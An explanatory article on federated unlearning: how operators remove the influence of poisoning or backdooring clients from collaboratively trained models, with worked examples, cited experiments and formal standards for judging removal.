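# Removing the influence of adversarial contributors from collaboratively trained models after the fact

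## What is a collaboratively trained model, and why are contributors removed afterwards?

Federated learning trains a single machine-learning model on data held by many parties, without collecting the data in one place. The parties, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client uses its own data to compute a proposed change to the shared model and sends only that change to a central server. The server combines the proposed changes and applies the result to the model.

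Because the server never sees the data behind a proposal, a client can send a harmful proposal. The operator may discover this only late in training or after releasing the model, and then has to remove that client's influence from a model that many honest contributions have also shaped. Researchers call this federated unlearning, a term that also covers removing honest people's data at their request.

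The technique dates from 2016 and is widely used. In *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report that Google has used it for next-word prediction, emoji suggestions and message replies on Android phones, and that Apple has used it for Siri's speech recognition and the QuickType keyboard. They also mention groups that train on medical records from several hospitals, and banks that jointly train fraud detectors. In *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks*, Ng, Daluwatta and colleagues (2026) add models that predict loan defaults and the oxygen needs of COVID-19 patients.

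### One round of training

For this purpose, a model is a long list of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them over many rounds, and w_t stands for the parameters the server holds in round t. *FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) describes a round as follows.

1. The server broadcasts w_t to the clients, or to a selection of them.
2. Client i computes the loss of w_t on its own data, a measure of how wrong the model's answers are. It then computes the gradient of that loss, which gives for each parameter how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased. This gradient is the client's update, g_i, and the client sends it to the server.
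3. The server combines the n updates with an aggregation rule A and moves the parameters against the result, by a step whose size depends on the learning rate η:

w_{t+1} = w_t − η·A(g_1, ..., g_n)

The formula has a minus sign because a gradient points towards higher loss. Some authors instead define the update as the client's locally trained model minus the model it received, which makes the sign a plus.

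Three aggregation rules recur in the research on removal. FedAvg takes an average weighted by the amount of data each client holds: A = Σ_i (|D_i|/|D|)·g_i, where |D_i| is the number of training examples client i holds and |D| is the total. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the n values that the clients sent for each parameter j: A_j = median(g_{1,j}, ..., g_{n,j}). The trimmed mean also works parameter by parameter. It discards the k largest and the k smallest values and averages the remaining n − 2k, where k must be smaller than n/2.

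To see how the rules differ, suppose that five clients hold equal amounts of data, honest clients send values close to 1 for some parameter, and attackers send 50.

| Values sent | FedAvg | Median | Trimmed mean (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 50 | 10.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 50, 50 | 20.6 | 1.1 | 17.4 |
| 0.9, 1.0, 50, 50, 50 | 30.4 | 50 | 33.7 |

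A single attacker can distort the average by any amount. The trimmed mean limits the distortion unless attackers outnumber the values it discards at one end, and the median limits it unless they are a majority.

### How attackers poison the model

Poisoning means sending manipulated updates, or training on manipulated data, to damage or steer the shared model. The attacker may have taken over genuine clients or enrolled fake ones.

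Untargeted poisoning aims to make the model wrong on as many inputs as possible. A common test case is the Trim attack, in which malicious clients choose updates that make the aggregated update differ as much as possible from what it would have been without them. It was designed to attack the trimmed mean, but Cao and colleagues note that it also works against FedAvg and the median.

A backdoor is harder to notice. The attacker picks a trigger, such as a patch of white pixels in the corner of an image, and a target label. The malicious clients copy their training examples, add the trigger to the copies, change the copies' labels to the target label, and train on the originals and copies together. They may also enlarge their updates to increase their effect on the model. The model behaves normally on ordinary inputs and gives the attacker's label whenever the trigger appears, so a routine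 accuracy test won't detect the backdoor. Some targeted attacks need no trigger. In one experiment in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024), malicious clients trained on pictures of unripe bananas labeled "cucumber".

The evidence that such attacks succeed comes from simulations. Cao and colleagues and Jia and colleagues each divided public benchmark data among at most 100 simulated clients and, by default, made a fifth of them malicious. Daly and colleagues report no poisoning incident in their account of Google's system. The experiments show that poisoning is feasible, but not how often it happens in practice.

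The median and the trimmed mean are robust aggregation rules, designed to withstand some malicious clients. They depend on honest values outnumbering or surrounding the false ones, as in the table above. In an experiment by Cao and colleagues on images of handwritten digits, 40 of 100 clients were malicious, but the trimmed mean discarded only the 20 highest and 20 lowest values. The backdoor worked on every triggered input.

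Robust rules can fail with fewer attackers if the honest clients' updates differ widely. This can happen because clients usually have different data, such as when one phone's owner writes about football and another's writes about tax law. A malicious value within the range of honest updates then doesn't stand out. Jia and colleagues tested four robust methods on data that varied between clients in this way, and the attacks still succeeded in many cases.

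### Why removal comes after the fact

An operator would prefer to catch attackers before their updates enter the model, but a single odd update is weak evidence of an attack. An honest client with unusual data may send one too, and the server cannot inspect the data to check. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) therefore aims to detect malicious clients from their updates alone.

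Many detectors therefore gather evidence over time. *FLDetector* (2022) predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones, averages the mismatch over a window of past rounds, and flags clients whose updates keep departing from the prediction. But the server may add a suspect's updates to the model during those rounds, and Cao and colleagues point out that malicious clients have often poisoned the model by the time the detector can identify them.

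Detection may also fail. When Jia and colleagues tested FLDetector against a simple backdoor on handwritten digits, it classified 96% of clients correctly. Against an attack that computes its updates by optimisation, it missed every attacker on all five data sets and wrongly flagged more than nine in ten honest clients. A client that follows the training procedure faithfully on poisoned data is particularly hard for this approach to detect, because its updates are as consistent as any other client's. Detectors also tend to assume that most clients are honest, and *FedUP* (2025) describes them as ineffective otherwise.

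If detection fails during training, the first sign of an attack may be a strange error in the released model. Jia and colleagues address this case, in which someone notices a misclassified input and the server traces it back to the clients responsible.

Even when the server knows which clients are malicious, it often does not know when the attack began. This rules out the most obvious repair, restoring a copy of the model saved just before the first malicious update. Attackers can also succeed without attacking in every round. In one of Jia and colleagues' tests, the backdoor worked on 73% of target inputs when malicious clients attacked only every fifth round, and on 68% when they attacked in every round.

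Expelling the attackers and continuing to train the model may also fail to remove their influence. In experiments, *Federated Unlearning* (Romandini, Mora and colleagues, 2024) found that what models had learned from particular clients faded very slowly after those clients left. This finding concerns clients' ordinary data rather than backdoors, so it is indirect evidence about attackers.

### Retraining from scratch

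The most direct remedy is to discard the model and train a new one from fresh parameters, repeating all the rounds with only the retained clients, meaning those that remain after the server excludes the identified attackers. Because no update from an excluded client enters the retrained model, researchers usually judge quicker methods against it. However, any attacker that the server has missed takes part in the retraining and can poison the model again.

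Most of the work of retraining falls on clients that did nothing wrong. If training took T rounds and every client took part in each, every retained client has to compute another T updates. Cao and colleagues trained their digit classifier, a small network, for 2,000 rounds. Production training runs are far larger. Daly and colleagues describe an earlier run for Google's Japanese keyboard model that took 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with 6,500 devices in each round. That comes to 19.5 million contributions from 8.5 million different phones. An English model took 85 days. An operator that retrained on this scale would have to withdraw the poisoned model, or leave it in use, for weeks.

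Retraining may not be possible. Clients join and leave all the time, and Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) observe in *A Survey on Federated Unlearning* that the server may struggle to bring back past clients. Phones that remain enrolled are also unreliable. In the Japanese run, 6.5 million devices received a training task at least once but never completed one.

In Google's newer system, devices upload encrypted training data once, and programs inside secure hardware on the server do the training, hidden even from the operator. Daly and colleagues present the design as an improvement in privacy, speed and coverage. It should also make retraining easier, since the server could repeat the rounds without involving the phones again. But the decryption keys expire (the paper uses 30 days as an example), so an operator who discovered an attack after that would have to collect the data again.

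### How researchers measure the result

Three measures appear throughout the research on removal. The test error rate is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model gets wrong. It reflects both the damage from untargeted poisoning and any harm the removal itself does to the model.

The attack success rate measures how much of a backdoor remains. Researchers exclude test inputs whose correct label is already the attacker's target, because a correct answer on them would look like a successful attack. They then add the trigger to the remaining inputs and calculate the share that the model assigns to the target label.

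A good removal method should bring the attack success rate and the test error rate close to those of the retrained model, which are rarely zero. In the digit experiment with 40 attackers, retraining without them cut the attack success rate from 1.00 to 0.01, with a test error rate of 0.07. Jia and colleagues report an attack without a trigger on small colour photographs. Their tracing method found 18 of the 20 attackers. Retraining without the clients it identified lowered the attack success rate from 17.4% to 5.6%, while accuracy rose slightly, from 81.9% to 82.8%. The remaining 5.6% could be due to the two attackers it missed or to the model's ordinary mistakes on unusual images. Finding out which would require a comparison with a model trained without all 20.

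Membership inference success, a measure from privacy research, is how often an outsider who examines the model correctly guesses whether a given example was in its training data. If half of the examples were in the training data, blind guessing scores 50%. After a successful removal, guesses about the removed client's data should be no more accurate than guesses made against the retrained model. For poisoning, this is weaker evidence than the attack success rate because it detects traces of data rather than harmful behaviour. A malicious client may also have invented its updates without training on anything, leaving no examples to test.

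### How this differs from deleting data for privacy

Much of the work on federated unlearning grew out of privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Romandini and colleagues identify two motives for the field, which are removing such data from trained models and erasing malicious contributions. The same methods often serve both purposes, but in quite different circumstances.

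A client that asks for deletion wants it to succeed. Liu and colleagues note that this client can do part of the work, because it has direct access to the data, and that it should be able to check the outcome. An attacker has no reason to help with either task, and may refuse, give false information, or disappear. The server then has to rely on its own records and the retained clients, and must verify the result itself.

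The aims also differ. Removal for privacy fails if any trace of the data can be recovered, even one that does no harm to the model. Removal for security is mainly meant to eliminate the harmful behaviour, so a faint statistical trace of the attacker may be tolerable.

Finally, a deletion request identifies whose data must be removed, but after an attack, the server has only a list of suspects from an imperfect detector. The list may include honest clients, and removing their influence takes useful knowledge out of the model. It may also miss some malicious clients, and because one attacker can control many clients, those that remain may be working towards the same goal as those removed.

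## How does one participant's contribution spread through the shared parameters?

A client's update enters the shared model in a single round. In the next round, every client trains from a model that contains that update, so each sends a different update than it otherwise would have. By the end of training, part of an attacker's influence lies in honest clients' updates, so the server cannot find all of it by examining the attacker's updates alone.

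### Influence as a difference between two runs

Researchers usually define a client's influence causally, as the difference between the trained model and the model that the same training would have produced if the client had never taken part.

The runs with and without the client must share their starting parameters and random choices. Otherwise, they would end with different parameters even if their clients were identical, and comparing them would mix the client's influence with the effects of chance. *Not All Retained Clients Are Equal* (Nguyen and Pham, 2026) lists the initial parameters, the server's selection of clients and the optimisation itself as sources of randomness in training.

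If the server originally picked the excluded client in some round, the comparison run needs a rule for the empty place. The remaining clients' weights also have to change so that they still add up to one. In *Split Federated Unlearning*, Chen, Lv and colleagues (2026) count these changes in participation and weighting as part of the client's influence.

An operator cannot normally observe the comparison run, for the same reasons that make retraining difficult. Romandini and colleagues note that removing a client's update from an early round invalidates every later model, because each was built on the one before it. The definition sets a target for removal methods, but it provides no direct way to measure how close they are to that target.

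### Direct and indirect effects

An attacker's updates directly change the shared parameters when the server adds them. They also have an indirect effect, because other clients then train from the altered model.

To separate the two, let w_t be the actual model after t rounds, w_t^R the model in the run without the attacker, and δ_t = w_t − w_t^R the gap between them. Let F_t(w) be the model that round t produces from a starting model w when all clients take part, and F_t^R(w) the model it produces with the retained clients only. Then the gap after the next round is

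δ_{t+1} = F_t(w_t) − F_t^R(w_t^R) = [F_t(w_t) − F_t^R(w_t)] + [F_t^R(w_t) − F_t^R(w_t^R)]

The first bracket is the round's direct effect, b_t. It compares a round with the attacker to a round without it, both starting from the same model, so it includes the attacker's own step and the change in the other clients' weights. The second bracket compares two rounds with the same retained clients but different starting models, so it measures how the round changes the existing gap between those models.

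If the server averages the updates and each update is a single gradient, the second bracket takes a simple form. A client's gradient changes when the model changes, and the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, gives the rate. The recursion becomes

δ_{t+1} = δ_t − ηH_tδ_t + b_t = (I − ηH_t)δ_t + b_t

where I is the identity matrix and H_t is the weighted average of the retained clients' Hessians, taken along the straight line between the two models. The term −ηH_tδ_t is the indirect effect in that round. Starting from δ_0 = 0 and applying the recursion T times gives

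δ_T = Σ_t (I − ηH_{T−1})···(I − ηH_{t+1})·b_t

Every round's direct effect passes through all the rounds that follow it. Chen and colleagues prove a formula of the same form, although they measure each direct effect at the model from the run without the client. They study split federated learning, in which each client runs the first part of the model and the server runs the rest. The server side and the client side average their parts separately, but the gradient for one part generally depends on the parameters of the other, so a change to either part spreads to the other.

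The formula also shows when old influence fades. If the factor for round t can stretch a gap by at most L_t, then by the end of training a direct effect has been multiplied by at most the product of the later L values. If these values are below one, the effect shrinks with every round. In directions where the loss curves downwards, as a neural network's loss can, the factor is above one and the gap grows. SIFU, a removal method that determines how far back to roll a model, relies on a related bound on a client's effect.

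### An example with one parameter

Suppose a model has a single parameter w and is trained by three clients with equal weight. Client i has the loss ½(w − c_i)², which is lowest at w = c_i, and its gradient is w − c_i. Each client's update therefore moves w towards c_i by an amount proportional to the distance between them. Two honest clients have c = 0 and c = 2, and an attacker has c = 10. The learning rate is 0.5 and the model starts at w = 0.

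With all three clients, the average gradient is w − 4, so each round moves the model half the remaining distance to 4. Without the attacker, the average gradient is w − 1, and the model moves towards 1 instead.

| Round | Model at start | Attacker's step | Honest clients' step | Model at start, no attacker | Honest clients' step, no attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +1.67 | +0.33 | 0 | +0.50 |
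| 2 | 2 | +1.33 | −0.33 | 0.5 | +0.25 |
| 3 | 3 | +1.17 | −0.67 | 0.75 | +0.125 |
| Final model, or sum of steps | 3.5 | +4.17 | −0.67 | 0.875 | +0.875 |

The model ends at 3.5. Without the attacker it would have ended at 0.875, so the attacker's influence is 2.625.

The recursion gives the same number. From any starting point, a round with the attacker ends 1.5 higher than a round without it, so b_t = 1.5 in every round. The second derivative of every client's loss is 1, so the factor is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The gap is 1.5 after the first round, 0.5 × 1.5 + 1.5 = 2.25 after the second, and 0.5 × 2.25 + 1.5 = 2.625 after the third. The direct effects add up to 4.5, and the honest clients' reactions offset 1.875 of that.

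If the server kept a record of every update, it could try to repair the model by subtracting the sum of the attacker's steps, which gives 3.5 − 4.17 = −0.67. This is far below 0.875, and below the value that either honest client prefers. The result is too low because the subtraction doesn't remove the honest clients' reactions to the attack. In rounds 2 and 3, they moved the model down (third column of numbers) because the attacker had pushed it too high for them.

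The server could instead start again from 0 and replay the honest clients' stored updates. Their average gradients were −1, 1 and 2, so the model moves by +0.5, −0.5 and −1.0 and ends at −1.0. Replay overshoots for the same reason as subtraction, but by more, because each honest client now has a weight of one half instead of one third.

A stored update is correct only for the model the client computed it on. At the start of round 2, the model was at 2, and the honest clients sent gradients of 2 and 0. Without the attacker, the model would have been at 0.5, and they would have sent 0.5 and −1.5. Each stored gradient is therefore too high by 1.5, which is the second derivative times the distance between the two models. Cao and colleagues' method, FedRecover, estimates this correction for every stored update.

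Excluding the attacker from only the last round does little better. Starting from 3, the two honest clients would bring the model to 2.0, still more than twice the clean value.

Some researchers use "causal" more narrowly. In *Causal Unlearning in Collaborative Optimization*, Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) compute a correction from the clients that hold the data to be deleted and give every other client a weight of zero, on the grounds that those clients never held the data. This may be a sensible way to limit side effects, but the honest clients in the example never held the attacker's data either, and their updates in rounds 2 and 3 would have been different without it. Under the definition by two runs, that difference is part of the attacker's influence.

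### Whether early or late contributions matter more

In the example, later rounds contribute more to the final gap of 2.625. The third round's direct effect accounts for 1.5, the second's for 0.75 and the first's for 0.375. Other cases may not follow this order, because the recursion's factors may shrink the gap in some rounds and widen it in others.

Nguyen and Pham argue that a client's influence depends on when it took part in training and how closely its updates came to align with those of other clients. They emphasize critical learning periods, when updates have unusually lasting effects. To find these periods, the server multiplies the learning rate by the weighted average of the participants' squared gradient lengths, which estimates how much one gradient step should reduce their loss. It marks a round as critical when this estimate rises by more than a set proportion over the previous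 round. On a set of clothing images, the test marked periods late in training as well as early ones.

Nguyen and Pham take from earlier research the finding that critical periods have a lasting effect, and their own experiments test a removal method based on it. If they are right, two attackers who sent equally harmful updates could leave very different amounts of damage, and counting the rounds each one attended would not show which did more.

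### What happens when a server replays stored updates

Cao and colleagues tested replay as a baseline that requires no further work from the clients. After excluding the attackers, the server started from a fresh model and applied the retained clients' stored updates round by round. They tried it on four data sets, covering digits, clothing, shopping records and smartphone movement data, with three aggregation rules and both untargeted and backdoor attacks. The resulting models performed close to random guessing.

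In *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and trained a model on handwritten digits for 2,000 rounds. The table shows the test error rates.

| Attack during training | Aggregation rule | Poisoned model | Replayed model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trim attack | FedAvg | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
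| Trim attack | Median | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| Trim attack | Trimmed mean | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Backdoor | FedAvg | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Backdoor | Median | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| Backdoor | Trimmed mean | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.06 |

An error rate of 0.90 is no better than guessing among ten digits. Replay made every model much worse than the poisoned model it was meant to repair. The replayed models had an attack success rate of 0.00 in all three backdoor tests, but they had lost the backdoor along with their ability to read digits.

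Honest clients' resistance to the attacker can't fully explain why replay fails, because replay also failed when they had little to resist. Under the median and the trimmed mean, the backdoor had already failed during training, with a success rate of 0.01 and little or no loss of accuracy.

A second cause is the lack of feedback. In ordinary training, if the model drifts away from a good value, the clients' next gradients point back towards it. In the example above, this feedback halves any gap in each round. Stored updates are fixed, so a small mismatch in one round stays in the model and later ones add to it. Excluding 20 of 100 clients is enough to create such a mismatch, because combining 80 updates gives a different result from combining 100. Over 2,000 rounds the errors can become very large. The experiments do not show how much of the failure comes from each cause, but both arise because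 the server applies updates to models other than the ones the clients computed them for.

### Rules that select values instead of averaging them

FedAvg averages the participants' updates, so an attacker's update has a definite share in each step. Updates don't have definite shares in a coordinate-wise median, where an attacker can affect the result by changing which honest value is in the middle.

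In the three-client example, the gradients are w, w − 2 and w − 10, so the median is always w − 2, the gradient of the second honest client. The server never uses the attacker's value, but removing the attacker changes the median to w − 1, halfway between the two remaining gradients. After three rounds, w is 1.75 with the attacker and 0.875 without it.

The attacker has doubled the parameter's final value without contributing any update to it, so there is no attacker update to subtract. Replaying the honest clients' stored updates doesn't work either, and ends at 0.25.

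The trimmed mean has a similar weakness. When the server discards an attacker's extreme value, an honest value that it would otherwise have discarded stays in the average.

With many clients, the shift in a single round may be small. Suppose 80 clients are honest and 20 attackers all send a very high value for some parameter. Without the attackers, the median lies between the 40th and 41st honest values. With them, it lies between the 50th and 51st. The result is still well inside the range of honest values, but the attackers can repeat the shift in every round and for every parameter. This may be why the Trim attack raised the error rate with the median from 0.06 to 0.41 in the test by Wang and colleagues, although only a fifth of the clients were malicious.

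Under selection, the gap can still be divided into two brackets, because that step is only algebra. But the form with the Hessian may not hold, because it assumes that the combined update changes smoothly with the model. Under the median, a small change in the model can make the server switch from one client's value to another's.

### How long influence lasts after a client leaves

If the attacker in the averaging example left after the third round and the honest clients continued, the gap would halve every round. After ten more rounds it would be less than 0.003. The gap shrinks because each honest client's loss has the same simple bowl shape, so training ends at the same point wherever it starts. But a neural network can end training with many different sets of parameters, and which set it reaches may depend on a client that left many rounds earlier.

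Romandini and colleagues observed the slow fading in a simulation. They divided 50,000 small photographs in 100 categories among 500 simulated clients, about 100 pictures each. They then took an image classifier with some 3.6 million parameters, already trained on a large image collection, and trained it for 100 more rounds. The server picked 20 clients per round. One client was eligible only for the first 50 rounds, in which it would be picked about twice on average. The researchers compared the resulting model with one trained without that client.

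How long the departed client's influence lasted depended on how the data were distributed among clients. When all clients held similar mixtures of categories, the influence remained visible throughout the second half of training. The model still classified that client's training pictures more accurately, and gave less uniform predictions on them, than the comparison model did. When clients held very different mixtures, the two models became hard to tell apart within a few rounds after the client left. Romandini and colleagues link this to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose what it has learned when it trains on a different kind of data.

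In a related experiment with 100 clients that had similar mixtures of data, including one particular client raised the model's accuracy on that client's own pictures from 76.8% to 87.0%. Accuracy on test pictures that no client had trained on was 79.4% without the client and 78.7% with it. Checking only general accuracy could therefore miss the client's influence.

An attacker's influence may fade at a different speed. A backdoor may fade more slowly, because honest clients' data don't contain the trigger, so later training would do little to change the model's response to it. Later training would do more to counteract an attack that made the model wrong on ordinary inputs, because honest clients train on such inputs.

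### Influence without a central server

In decentralised learning, which has no server, each participant trains its own version of the model on local data, sends the parameters to its neighbours in a network, and then averages the parameters it receives. A contribution reaches direct neighbours in one round, their neighbours in the next, and so on.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DICE*, developed a way to measure this spread. The name stands for "data influence cascade". Their starting point is leave-one-out influence, a standard measure in statistics: train with and without an example and compare the loss of the two models on a chosen test example. DICE applies the same idea to a batch of training data that participant j uses in round t. The one-hop measure has two parts:

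1. The direct part is the change in participant j's own test loss when it trains on the batch.
2. The indirect part covers the participants that receive j's parameters. For each one, it compares the test loss after averaging with the loss it would have had if j had sent its parameters from before training on the batch.

The measure weights each change by that participant's importance and adds the results. A negative total means that the batch helped. The measure also includes participants further away, comparing those s steps from j after s rounds because the influence takes that long to reach them.

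Computing the comparison exactly would mean repeating part of the training for every batch. Zhu and colleagues therefore approximate it with gradients. When participants train by simple gradient steps, the estimated influence of j's batch z on its neighbour k is

−η·q_k·W_{k,j}·∇L(θ_j; z)·∇L(θ_k; z′)

Here q_k is the importance of participant k, W_{k,j} is the weight that k gives to j's parameters when averaging, and θ_j and θ_k are the two participants' models, with θ_k taken after averaging. The last two terms are the gradient of j's training loss and the gradient of k's loss on the test example z′. If these gradients point in similar directions, j's training step also reduces k's test loss and the estimate is negative, while opposite directions mean the step increases that loss.

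For longer paths, the estimate multiplies the averaging weights along the path and includes a factor of the form I − ηH for intermediate participants. The same kind of factor carries the gap forward in the recursion for a central server. If every participant gives each neighbour a weight of one third, a two-step path has a weight of one ninth. Zhu and colleagues conclude that influence decays exponentially with distance. FedAvg corresponds to a network in which all participants are connected with equal weight, so a contribution reaches everyone in the first round and no participant is less exposed because of distance.

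Zhu and colleagues first compared the one-hop estimate with the actual change in loss after removing a batch, using a ring of 32 participants with 512 images each. The two measures agreed closely for different image sets and network types. They then gave a participant five neighbours, one with randomly labelled training data. The faulty neighbour usually stood out with a high score, meaning that it raised the test loss. Finally, they gave the same batch to different participants in a network of 16. The batch had much more influence when its holder had large outgoing weights, so an attacker's position may matter as much as its data.

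The close agreement applies to one batch and one step through the network, so the estimate may not stay accurate over many steps or for everything a participant sent during a long training run. Random labels are also easy to detect because they raise the loss on ordinary test examples. A backdoor is designed to leave that loss almost unchanged, so the score would probably miss it unless the test example contained the trigger.

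## What counts as having removed a contribution?

The usual target for removal is the retrained model, and researchers have proposed several standards for judging whether a repair comes close enough to it. The main ones, from the most demanding to the least, are:

| Standard | What the repaired model must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Same distribution | The repair produces every possible model with the same probability as retraining does |
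| (ε, δ) indistinguishability | These probabilities may differ, but only by a factor e^ε and a margin δ |
| Bounded distance | The parameters lie within a set distance of the retrained model's parameters |
| Matching behaviour | The model performs like the retrained model on chosen tests, such as the attack success rate |

### The same distribution as retraining

Because training is partly random, a removal method can't be expected to reproduce one particular retrained model. Exact removal requires it to match the probabilities instead. If U is the model after removal and R the retrained model, then for every set S of possible models

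P(U ∈ S) = P(R ∈ S)

Yin, Yao and colleagues (2026) state this condition in *Efficient Exact Unlearning for Federated Zeroth-Order Optimization* for deleting some of a client's training examples, and it carries over to deleting a whole client. They also apply it to the records the server saves for later removals. Otherwise, traces of an attacker could survive in those records and return to the model the next time the server used them.

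Retraining meets this standard by definition. Some cheaper procedures also meet it, if the operator has designed the training for them.

### Indistinguishability within ε and δ

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, relaxed the equation into two inequalities, which must hold for every set S:

P(U ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(R ∈ S) + δ

P(R ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(U ∈ S) + δ

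A method with a proof of these inequalities provides certified removal. The terms are as follows.

- S can be any set of models, for example all those in which a backdoor works on more than half of triggered inputs.
- The probabilities cover the random choices made in training and removal.
- ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities. The factor e^ε is 1 when ε = 0, about 1.11 when ε = 0.1 and about 2.72 when ε = 1.
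- δ is a small probability that allows exceptions to the ratio. It is unrelated to the gap δ_t between two training runs.
- The first inequality stops the method from producing some kinds of model too often, and the second stops it from producing them too rarely.

Suppose the backdoor works in 1% of retrained models because of ordinary mistakes. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, it can work in at most about 2.7% of repaired models. The guarantee therefore limits bad behaviour even if nobody has thought to test for it.

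The formula also limits how well an observer can tell removal from retraining. If δ = 0 and a model is equally likely to have come from either, an observer who sees only that model can identify its origin correctly at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) of the time, which is 52.5% for ε = 0.1 and 73.1% for ε = 1.

With ε = 0 and δ = 0, the inequalities reduce to exact removal. Larger values allow weaker removal. For example, a method could return the poisoned model unchanged with probability δ and retrain it otherwise. This method would satisfy both inequalities even with ε = 0, so a guarantee offers little protection unless δ is tiny.

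Guo and colleagues wrote their definition for a single training example. *SIFU* (Fraboni, Van Waerebeke and colleagues, 2022) applies it to a whole client in a model trained with FedAvg. *Upcycling Noise for Federated Unlearning* (2024) does the same with the δ = 0 version.

### A bound on parameter distance

Many methods aim to bring the parameters w_U close to the retrained model's parameters w_R, as measured by the ordinary distance ‖w_U − w_R‖, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Fraboni and colleagues use the same distance to measure the gap between the runs with and without a client.

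Two models can be close together and still be distinguishable. In the example with one parameter, retraining always ends at 0.875, so a method that always returned 0.876 would be only 0.001 away. But if S contains only 0.876, the result falls in S with probability 1 after removal and 0 after retraining, so the inequalities fail for every ε unless δ = 1. Guo and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a regression model has one weight for each training example. The weight is exactly zero if the example was absent from training, so even a tiny weight left after removal shows that the example was used.

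Random noise can turn a distance bound into an (ε, δ) guarantee by hiding the remaining difference. If the distance is at most Ψ, Fraboni and colleagues add normally distributed noise to every parameter, with standard deviation

σ = Ψ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

They compare the result with a retrained model that has received the same kind of noise. For ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the noise σ must be about 9.7 times the remaining distance Ψ. A distance of 0.001 needs noise of about 0.01, which would do little harm in the example. Hiding all of the attacker's influence, 2.625, would need noise of about 25, far larger than the parameter.

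A small distance between two models' weights also doesn't guarantee that they behave similarly. Suppose a model computes a score by adding up 10,000 inputs, each multiplied by its own weight, and every weight is 0.001 higher than in the retrained model. The Euclidean distance between the two sets of weights is 0.1. If ordinary inputs are a random mixture of +1 and −1, the errors mostly cancel and the two models' scores differ by about 0.1. But if an attacker sets every input to +1, the score is 10 higher than the retrained model's.

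The four standards also cannot be strictly ranked. A method that matches the distribution of retrained models may return parameters far from those of any particular retrained model, just as two retrained models may be far from each other. For this reason, Tu, Hu and Ma (2024), in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, consider parameter distance an unreliable test.

A deeper objection to judging removal by parameters is that different data can lead to the same model (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021, *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*). For instance, three honest clients with c = 3, 4 and 5 would have taken the one-parameter model to 3.5, where it ended with the attacker. Thudi and colleagues show that a dishonest operator can exploit this in neural networks by finding other examples that produce nearly the same training steps,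 then claiming that the deleted data was not used. They conclude that removal is a property of the procedure, so an outsider has to audit the procedure and cannot rely on the final parameters as proof. The same applies to certified removal, because its formula describes the probabilities of a procedure's results, which no single result can confirm.

### Matching behaviour

The weakest standard looks only at what the model does. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, define it as a limit on the average squared difference between two models' predictions over m test inputs:

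(1/m) Σ_i ‖Pred(w_U, x_i) − Pred(w_R, x_i)‖² ≤ ε

Here ε is a tolerance. An operator dealing with a backdoor would include inputs containing the trigger in the test, or compare attack success rates directly.

Two models can behave identically and still have very different parameters. If a model's output is a·b·x, then a = 2, b = 3 and a = 6, b = 1 give the same output for every input. Comparing behavior has limits too, because a test covers only what its designers thought of. A low attack success rate for one trigger doesn't rule out a second trigger. It also may not mean the model is useful, since the replayed digit classifiers lost almost all their accuracy along with the backdoor.

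Membership inference also needs care as a measure of removal. Tu and colleagues note that retraining doesn't always get the lowest score, because the attacks used to infer membership make mistakes. A method can therefore score better than retraining without removing more. They propose repeating the test over many splits of the data, so that every example is in the removed set as often as in a set never used for training. This cancels out an attack's bias towards particular examples, and no attack has any advantage against a retrained model.

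Models that are similar on one measure may still differ on another. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) examined whether smooth paths of low loss connect models after removal, and found that models in the same low-loss region could still differ substantially on measures of privacy.

### When the observer keeps the original model

The (ε, δ) formula compares the repaired model with the retrained one, but an observer may also have a copy of the poisoned model. Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues (2025), in *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?*, built a stricter definition around such an observer, in the form of a game:

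1. The observer chooses a data set. The operator trains a model on it and hands over the model, along with descriptions of the training and removal methods.
2. The observer chooses the data to remove.
3. The operator produces one model by removal and another by retraining, and presents them in random order.
4. The observer guesses which is which.

A method passes if no observer with realistic computing power can do noticeably better than 50%.

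Brimhall and colleagues prove that a deterministic removal method, one that always gives the same output for the same input, cannot pass if training is random. The observer can run the method on the original model and look for an exact match in the parameters, which retraining would almost never produce by chance. If training is deterministic, a method can pass only by producing exactly the retrained model.

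This result is consistent with certified removal, even though the method of Guo and colleagues is deterministic once training has ended, because the observer has different information under the two definitions. Suppose that the one-parameter training ends by adding a random number Z, so that the original model is 3.5 + Z. Subtracting the attacker's influence of 2.625 gives 0.875 + Z. Retraining gives 0.875 plus a new random number, so the two results have the same distribution. The subtraction therefore counts as exact removal, but anyone who holds the original can recognise the model that is exactly 2.625 lower. Passing the game is harder than meeting any of the four standards.

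Brimhall and colleagues also tested whether observers could win in practice. They trained image classifiers on small photographs in ten categories and tried four removal methods, running 128 trials for each setting. One of their tests measured how much a candidate's predictions differed from the original model's on slightly altered copies of the removed photographs. Observers guessed correctly more than 60% of the time for every size of removed set, and every time when the set was an entire category.

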